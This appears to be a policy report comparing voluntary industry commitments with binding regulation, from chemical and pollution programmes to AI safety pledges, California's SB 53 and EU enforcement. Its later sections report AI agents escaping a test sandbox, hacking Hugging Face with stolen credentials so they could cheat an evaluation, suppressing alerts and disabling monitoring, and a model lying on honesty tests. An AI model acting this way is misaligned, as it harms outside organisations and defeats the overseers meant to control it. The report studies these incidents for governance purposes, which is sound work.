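The apparent slowdown among the programme's members was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. That method compares each company with itself over time, so the estimate relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members down, but more confident that it did not speed them up.

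They also compared the years before and after the programme began. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members. This may be because the programme drew public attention to the companies outside it. Emissions from the whole industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could point to real progress even though its members had done no better than other companies.

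The study has several weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start and left them less room to improve. The main models explained less than 7 percent of the variation in companies' progress. The models also covered only toxic releases, not accidents, although an accident had done much to prompt the programme.

King and Lenox suggest that membership worked partly as insurance, because a company sued after an accident could say it had followed accepted industry practice. Outsiders also found it harder to tell careful members from careless ones, since both belonged to the same programme. A voluntary commitment thus produced the same kind of false assurance that critics worry weak AI laws will create.

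The nuclear industry offers a more favourable example. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and rate their own plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees that credits the institute with reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer companies to watch, and regulation limited competition between them. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

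In 2005 the chemical association began requiring its members to get outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either.

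A likely reason is that the certifiers checked whether a company had the required management systems, and a company can have them without reducing pollution. The result may also depend on who chooses and pays the auditor, which an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested. King later reported in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members with outside pressure or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

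The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still runs the programme. The council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, it is unclear how much of that cut is due to the programme.

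### The 33/50 programme and its numerical targets

In 1991 the EPA started a voluntary programme called 33/50, which aimed to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Companies could set their own goals and faced no penalty for refusing to join or for dropping out. The agency offered those that joined certificates, favourable publicity and technical information. Of 10,167 eligible companies, 1,294 joined. These companies had produced more than 60 percent of the releases in 1988.

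The programme reached its 50 percent target in 1994, a year early, according to the EPA's final record (1999). The table shows how much releases fell.

| Companies | 1988–1990, before the programme | 1990–1995, during the programme | 1988–1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 20.5% | 54.6% | 63.9% |
| Did not join | 7.1% | 35.8% | 40.4% |

Participants did better during the programme, but they had also done better before it existed. The EPA measured progress from 1988, so its total includes cuts made before the programme. Companies had already made 31 percent of the reduction that the 1995 target required by the end of 1990, and the agency sent its first invitations in March 1991.

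A binding law also contributed. One of the 17 chemicals, the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane, damages the ozone layer, and the United States banned its production from 1996 under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol. This solvent accounted for a fifth of the total reduction between 1988 and 1996. The ban doesn't explain the whole reduction, since releases of the chemicals that don't damage the ozone layer also fell by half between 1988 and 1995.

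Of the 779 participating companies whose pledges the EPA could measure against 1988 levels, 186 fell short. Together, those 186 had promised to cut their releases by 54 million pounds but cut only 14 million, all of it before the programme began. Their releases rose slightly between 1990 and 1995.

Economists have disagreed for years about how much of the overall reduction in toxic releases to credit to the 33/50 programme. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies from 1991 to 1993. They adjusted for the possibility that some kinds of companies were more likely to join, and found that joining significantly reduced toxic releases. Joining also lowered companies' current return on investment, which suggests that participants took costly steps.

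Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, reached the opposite conclusion. (This is Neha Khanna; Madhu Khanna wrote the earlier study.) They studied manufacturers from 19 industry groups and attributed the decline between 1991 and 1995 to a trend independent of the programme.

*Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) attributes the difference between the two results to time effects, which are changes that affect all companies in a given year. If a cheaper, cleaner solvent lets every manufacturer cut its releases by 10 percent a year, a company that joined the programme in 1991 will have lower releases in 1993 than in 1990. A study that ignores the general trend will credit the programme with the fall.

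Innes and Sam also allowed for time effects, but they studied a broader range of manufacturers (319 companies) and found that the programme did reduce pollution. They found too that regulators scrutinised participants less afterwards, and that companies joined partly because they expected this, although the EPA had said that participants would get "no relief from normal enforcement attention". If Innes and Sam are right, the programme attracted companies partly because they were already subject to a law and inspections. An AI developer that no agency inspects would not have this reason to join a voluntary programme.

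In a later study, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) tried to remove such incentives. They studied 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies that had all joined, and compared plants that had made their own commitments with plants that hadn't. A plant gained little from its own commitment, because the EPA recognized the parent company even if only one of its plants took part. Plants with commitments did not cut their releases any more than plants without them. But if a parent company's pledge led it to clean up all its plants, both groups would have improved equally, and the comparison would not show the effect.

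The most favourable later evidence comes from *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), which found that participants cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants. The estimated effect was weaker when the study counted participation by company.

The programme does seem to have changed how companies handled waste. McGuire, Hoang and Prakash (2017), in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, studied about 12,000 plants and found that participants became more likely both to prevent waste and to recycle or treat it. After the programme ended, only the effect on recycling and treatment lasted, with a shift towards treatment, which the EPA considered the least desirable of these methods.

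Both programmes are weak evidence for voluntary commitments. A 2007 review in the magazine Resources looked at several such programmes and concluded that they can play an important role but are hard to recommend to governments that want major changes in behaviour. Governments that worry about catastrophic AI risks want major changes, at least from developers that do little testing today.

### Two British disclosure laws

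A weakly enforced law can work almost as badly as a voluntary commitment. Britain has two laws that require companies to publish information about a social problem. Neither sets a fixed fine for failing to publish, but companies have obeyed one far more than the other.

| | Modern slavery statements | Gender pay gap reports |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015 | Regulations of 2017 under the Equality Act 2010 |
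| Who must report | Companies doing business in the UK with a turnover of at least £36 million | Employers in Great Britain with at least 250 employees |
| What they publish | The steps they have taken against slavery in their business and supply chains, or a statement that they have taken none | A fixed set of figures, including the average and median gap in hourly pay between men and women |
| Where | Their own website, with an optional government register since 2021 | Their own website and a compulsory government register |
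| Who can act | A government minister, by asking a court for an injunction | The Equality and Human Rights Commission, by investigating and then going to court |

In 2019 an independent review of the Modern Slavery Act, led by the politicians Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, estimated that about 40 percent of companies were ignoring section 54. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaigning organisation that collected the statements, gave the same figure in *Modern Slavery Act: Five Years of Reporting* (2021) and added that the government had not obtained an injunction against any company for failing to report.

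The centre concluded that the law had not significantly improved what companies did about forced labour. It had no comparison group of similar companies that the law did not cover, so it could not rule out a modest effect. But a company could comply fully by publishing a sentence saying it had done nothing, and many of the longer statements were too general to check.

Compliance with the pay gap rules was much better. Around 1,500 employers missed the first deadline in April 2018. The commission wrote to them and threatened further action, and by August it announced that every employer it believed to be covered had reported. It did not need to obtain a fine. In March 2020 the government suspended enforcement because of the pandemic, and only about half of employers reported by the usual deadline. The pandemic also disrupted many businesses that spring, so the suspension may explain only part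 of the drop.

The reports also affected pay. *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*, by Duchini, Simion, Turrell and Blundell, compared employers slightly above the 250-employee threshold with employers slightly below it, before and after the rules took effect. It found that the duty to report closed about 19 percent of the gender pay gap, mainly by slowing the growth of men's pay, which is probably not what most supporters of the law had hoped for. The estimate is weak evidence about very large employers, because the comparison depends on companies near the threshold.

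The pay gap duty is simpler than the slavery duty because an employer can calculate the figures from its payroll, while a retailer may have thousands of suppliers and know little about most of them. The compulsory register made it easy to see which employers had not reported and to compare the rest. Journalists at the Financial Times used it to find employers whose figures were statistically improbable. The commission then followed up with letters, which cost very little.

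The two laws differ in all of these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. The pay gap rules do show that a law without large fines can achieve nearly full compliance with a duty to publish, so small penalties aren't proof that a law will fail. But section 54 shows that a weakly enforced law can also have poor compliance.

### Promises that companies make under an active regulator

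Companies often make promises about conduct the law already covers. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under an EPA policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations, and the study examined which of these plants followed through.

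Plants were more likely to keep their commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through, although they had the most to correct. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can make use of companies' willingness to obey the law but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

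The finding about threats complicates the case for voluntary commitments. In Segerson and Miceli's bargaining model, a stronger threat of legislation leads companies to promise more. Short and Toffel's results suggest that a company that promises under direct pressure may be less committed to following through. Both can be right because the model explains how much companies promise, while Short and Toffel studied whether they keep their promises. Their evidence also concerns threats to punish a particular plant, whereas AI companies mostly face the prospect of a new law covering the whole industry.

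The study was observational. Regulators chose which plants to watch closely, and plants chose whether to commit, so unmeasured differences between the plants could explain some of the results.

### Two weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself.

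The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, joined it and then expanded its biological weapons programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the treaty gave them no right to visit the site. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged it in 1992.

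The duty was binding throughout those years, but it did not stop or reveal the violation. The decisive evidence came from an insider. Supporters of weakly enforced AI laws also count on insiders to report breaches, and the Soviet case shows how long that can take when reporting is dangerous.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has a permanent inspectorate of around 500 staff, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Members must declare their stockpiles and the factories that could make such weapons, and inspectors visit to check. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023.

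Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention did not prevent every violation. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later found that its air force had kept using chemical weapons, killing civilians with nerve gas and chlorine. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, which was a mild punishment for these attacks. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none ever has. Inspectors made the violations much harder to deny, but the response still depended on what other governments were willing to do.

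The treaties differ in more than inspection, which makes them harder to compare. The Soviet Union violated the biological treaty during the Cold War, and the chemical treaty began after it. Chemical arsenals are also easier to inspect, because an army needs tonnes of the agent. A biological programme can start from a small sample and use the same equipment as a vaccine factory. When the United States rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons in 2001, it argued that inspectors would miss violations and could expose companies' trade secrets. The biological treaty may therefore lack inspectors partly because violations are hard to find.

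### Whether treaties change behaviour or attract the willing

Most countries keep most of their treaty commitments, but they may sometimes have done the same without the treaty. The United States, for example, gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969, years before the Biological Weapons Convention required it to, so its later compliance is little evidence of the treaty's effect. Two political scientists debated this problem using a case with much better data.

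Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement commits countries not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions, but members can put off accepting this duty for years. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that countries that had accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions than those that had not, even after adjusting for economic conditions. She attributed this largely to reputation, because a government that breaks a legal commitment alarms investors more than one that never made it. Governments were also more likely to comply when other countries in their region did.

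Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, replied that the countries that accepted Article VIII differed from the others from the start in ways Simmons's data did not capture. A government that already intends to keep payments free has little to lose by accepting. Suppose that 90 percent of the countries that accept comply, compared with 50 percent of the others. If 85 percent of the accepting countries would have complied without the commitment, the treaty accounts for 5 of the 40 percentage points separating the two groups. Von Stein used a statistical model that allows for such unobserved differences and found that the legal commitment itself had little effect.

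Simmons and Hopkins answered von Stein the same year in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They agreed that selection was a real problem but pointed out that a treaty can both attract willing countries and hold them to their promise when their circumstances later change. They criticised von Stein's model for relying on strong statistical assumptions. When they instead compared countries that had accepted the commitment with otherwise similar countries that had not, most of the effect Simmons had found remained. This matching can only account for differences that researchers have measured, so it doesn't fully answer von Stein's objection.

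Selection can also work in the other direction. Responsible Care attracted dirtier companies, which had more to gain from the programme's good name. The AI companies that signed the White House and Seoul commitments may have been unusually careful, or they may have had the most reason to worry about their reputation. Simply comparing signatories with other developers could therefore make the pledges look better or worse than they are. SB 53 reduces this problem because its coverage depends on a company's revenue and the size of its models, although a developer can still try to stay below the thresholds.

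### What AI shares with these cases

Like the chemical companies of 1989, AI developers write their own targets, assess much of their own progress, and could all be damaged by a disaster at one of them. But outsiders know much less about AI developers. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a separate law forced every plant to report its emissions each year, whether or not its owner had joined. No comparable database records how thoroughly each AI developer tests its models or how often it overrides its safety staff. Even with such records, researchers could not easily count the outcomes that matter most, because the catastrophes that AI laws are meant to prevent, unlike daily toxic releases, are rare or have never occurred.

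Compliance should be easier to check in AI than it was for British officials, who had to keep track of thousands of employers. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so anyone can check whether each has published a safety framework, even without a central register. SB 53's publication duties resemble the pay gap rules in this respect, and they should achieve high compliance if the attorney general writes to companies that miss a deadline. The content of a framework is closer to that of a modern slavery statement, because companies write it in their own words and it has no standard figure for ranking developers.

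The small number of companies also makes the nuclear institute an attractive model, and the White House accord's regular meetings on standards are a step toward it. But American nuclear operators were under less pressure to compete, so they gave up little by sharing safety information. AI developers compete intensely for customers and staff, and they have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant based on the institute's evidence. The European Commission comes closest, with powers to demand information and impose fines.

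Detecting violations of AI rules has something in common with detecting violations of both weapons treaties. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre that uses as much electricity as a town, which is harder to hide than a biological laboratory. But the computers' activity is as hard to see from outside as the work in a Soviet vaccine factory was. An inspector could confirm that a developer had trained a large model but would need access to the developer's records and staff to find out whether it had skipped a safety test.

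## What AI companies have done under pledges and under the first binding laws

Researchers have compared some of the AI industry's safety pledges with what the companies later published. The record under binding law is shorter. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and the first public dispute over it began a few weeks later. A New York City law on hiring software has a longer record, but it covers a very different kind of risk.

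### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if documents it had itself published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports, showed that it had done what the question described.

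The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored highest, with at least 60 percent each: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

Companies did worst on the promise to protect unreleased model weights. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of the 11 develop few models of their own, so the promise didn't suit them well, but the group also includes Meta and Nvidia, which do develop models.

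A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company with good security may prefer not to describe it. Scores based on public evidence therefore partly measure how much companies disclose.

The wording also makes it hard to say what counts as a breach. The text that seven companies signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. A company whose next model was weaker than GPT-4 could say the commitments didn't apply to that model. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

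We also can't tell from the study how much the pledge itself achieved, because it has no comparable scores from before July 2023. OpenAI might have tested its models and reported the results without the pledge. One of the study's recommendations is that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether they did anything they wouldn't otherwise have done.

### The Seoul commitments

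The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) rated the 12 frameworks that companies published after the summit, using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52 percent, so most developers could have improved considerably by adopting practices from each other's frameworks.

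These ratings cover what the frameworks contain, not whether companies follow them. xAI is the clearest case of a company apparently not following them. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, describes the case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework that consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August, six months after the deadline.

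The August version set an unusually clear limit, under which xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models make statements they have reason to believe are false. One week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for programming. Gallagher replies that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's behalf, as programming models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 percent of the time, just under the limit.

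In August 2025, no law required xAI to follow its framework, so critics could only publicise the discrepancy. They could do that because xAI had set a numerical limit and published the score.

### Two early transparency laws

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that a binding duty to publish can also have little visible effect. The law, enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use certain software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. They must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use the software. The audit compares how often the software favours candidates of different sexes and ethnic groups. Fines run from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones.

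For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. They found audit results from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3 percent).

Most of the other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover them, because it applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly. An employer can keep a human recruiter in the process, conclude that the software plays a minor part and publish nothing. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or has no duty under it.

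City officials had more authority than the students but made little use of it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law in its first two years. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. The city's general helpline sent three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the wrong place. Job applicants may also not know that software rejected them, so few are in a position to complain.

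The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. The rules and fines were the same, so the difference came from how closely each office checked. A low number of recorded violations is therefore poor evidence of compliance when the agency recording them rarely checks.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data used to train any model released since the start of 2022. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes in a commentary that the law doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be and has no enforcement provision of its own. The attorney general would probably have to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, and had not begun to do so when the commentary appeared.

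xAI nevertheless sued California in December 2025 to stop the law. It argued that AB 2013 violated its right to free speech and would force it to reveal trade secrets. A judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown that it was likely to succeed, as The American Bazaar reported. The suit is a small piece of evidence that companies take a binding duty seriously even when nobody is enforcing it. xAI simply published its Seoul framework late, but it went to court over AB 2013. The contents of the two duties may explain part of the difference, since training data is commercially sensitive and a company can write a safety framework without giving much away.

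### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model was the first OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. That category covers models that could contribute to significant cyber harm, especially if automated or used at scale.

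For models with high cybersecurity risk, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misuse by users and safeguards to stop the model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the second kind. Because SB 53 was in force by then, the group presented this as a violation of state law.

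OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk coincided with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It had explained this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model, which it had concluded was not highly autonomous. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring the safeguards on the basis of the "high" rating alone.

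That conclusion was open to dispute. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the field on tests of autonomous work. It also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

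Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher cites two other AI safety commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, who reached the same view. She also notes that the safety report's introduction refers to "activating associated safeguards", while a later page acknowledges that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. But none of these critics can settle what the document means in law.

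If a court found that OpenAI had violated SB 53, good faith might not excuse the company, because good faith is an excuse under the law only for false statements, not for failing to follow a framework. A sincere misreading could still reduce the penalty. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by publicly changing the disputed sentence. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 sets such a low bar.

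The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of late 2026, no penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed. The office may have investigated and found no violation, may still be investigating or may never have started. Other developers can't tell which, so they have learned little about how strictly California will read their frameworks.

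Google faced similar criticism the same month. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said that further tests had confirmed the update was safe to launch.

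A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, a new model with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on it, but Google's statement contradicts this. Even if Google was right about the underlying model, its framework refers to performance, and the score had more than doubled.

The table sets these two cases beside xAI's, which arose before SB 53 took effect.

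| Release | What the framework promised | What critics say the company did | The company's explanation | SB 53 in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | No deployment of a model that lies more than half the time on MASK | Released a model that lied 71.9 percent of the time | The limit didn't apply to a programming model | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Safeguards against a misbehaving model when cybersecurity risk is high | Released the model without them | The model also had to have long-range autonomy | Yes |
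| Google's Deep Think update, February 2026 | New evaluations after a material increase in performance | Relied on evaluations of the earlier model | The underlying model was the same, and further tests found the update safe | Yes |

In each case the company interpreted its own promise in the way that allowed the release. SB 53 doesn't seem to have stopped this, but it meant that OpenAI had to defend its interpretation as legal compliance and that an official could test it in court. Three cases chosen by one watchdog can't show how often developers follow their frameworks without dispute. Google's case also depends on whether the promise was part of the framework it uses to comply with SB 53, because a developer can keep a separate voluntary document, as Anthropic does.

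### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious test of California's powers came from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing experimental models in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. The models controlled about 700 agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) that took part in an attack on Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to enter Hugging Face's servers.

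OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test. By its account, they broke out with the narrow goal of finding secret information that would help them cheat on the evaluation. The company said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the company called the episode a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention when agents misbehave.

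California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16, about four months after the attack, he sued the company in San Francisco. Reuters described the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

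#### What California alleges

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while failing to follow its own internal policies.

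The complaint describes other incidents, including unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these were cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that briefly reached a website it shouldn't have could presumably count as one of these cases.

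California claims that OpenAI misled people about safety and let its agents enter other organisations' systems, violating the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants the court to penalise OpenAI, order safer testing and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

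California is asking for the $2,500 penalty from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two named OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. They would owe far more if the court counted a violation for every customer who relied on a misleading statement.

OpenAI rejects the accusations. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three outside organisations. But Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

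The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's cooperation. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Pusateri says in Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

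#### Whether SB 53 applied

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute. Neither the title page nor the introduction cites SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another statute. But California requests the per-violation penalty in the Unfair Competition Law.

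The omission is striking because the state's allegations closely resemble breaches of SB 53's main duties. The state accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about its safeguards and of not following its own policies.

Bonta's office has not explained the choice, but several reasons are plausible. SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for a penalty, while the general laws let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. To win under SB 53, the state would also have to connect the conduct to a catastrophic risk or to a specific promise in the published framework, whereas under the Unfair Competition Law it can be enough to show that a statement was likely to mislead the public. OpenAI's "internal policies" may also include documents that SB 53 doesn't cover.

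It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack to the state. Under SB 53, companies must report a loss of control only if it leads to death or injury. Published accounts of the attack mention neither, and they describe no harm close to the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

The law's separate rule on models that deceive their developers might still apply, because it doesn't require an injury. The rule exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. California would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than merely finding a security flaw, and that the deception increased catastrophic risk.

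A later disclosure may fit this definition better. According to the Associated Press, the complaint notes that in October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so by deception during ordinary work, whether the incident met the definition would then depend on how much it raised the risk of a catastrophe. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI reported either incident under SB 53, because the state keeps these reports confidential. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, but without naming companies.

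After the attack, OpenAI itself asked California to extend SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes a statement in which the company proposed that developers be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI thought SB 53 didn't already require such monitoring. So an attack by hundreds of agents on another company may have fallen largely outside the main American law on frontier AI.

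#### What brought the attack to light

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, and none of the mechanisms SB 53 created seems to have exposed it. Reuters reports that AI companies disclosed other escapes weeks or months after they happened, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. On September 16 OpenAI published a voluntary policy for disclosing such incidents, promising to lean towards transparency when unsure how much an incident mattered.

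The legal pressure that followed also relied mostly on general law. Fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, and the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, opened an industry-wide inquiry. Florida has no law like SB 53, but Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that the state's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight.

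California could probably have investigated and sued even if SB 53 had never passed, so the case is better evidence for the force of general law than for the force of a weakly enforced AI law. It also gives some support to voluntary commitments, because a company that misleads the public about a voluntary safety practice can face the same kind of suit. But the state acted only after a visible attack on another company.

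The lawsuit may produce more information than SB 53's reports have. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could yield a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling before trial.

In September, the three legislators who wrote the state laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, called on leading developers to negotiate a pact on the pace of AI development, with independent verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as saying that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They stressed that the pact should not replace legislation, but they thought it could do something their binding laws could not yet do.

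### Early enforcement in the European Union

The European Commission has stronger powers than any American state, but it has had all of them for only a few months. During the first year of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, it could not impose fines, and it said it would work with signatories of the Code of Practice that had not yet put every measure in place. Since August 2026, it has been able to impose fines, including for incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

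Most leading American developers signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission warned that developers that don't sign may receive more requests for information, because its AI Office will know less about how they comply. This gives companies a reason to sign apart from fines, since answering them takes time and may reveal information they would rather keep private.

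Outsiders will find it hard to see whether the Commission carries out this warning, because it doesn't have to publish its requests. Meta could be facing many more questions than OpenAI without the public knowing. Fines would be public but may take much longer. Under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, the Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and two years later fined it €120 million, the first fine under the act. At a similar pace, an investigation of an AI developer that began in August 2026 would end in 2028, so we can't tell from the first months of enforcement whether the Commission will use its powers.

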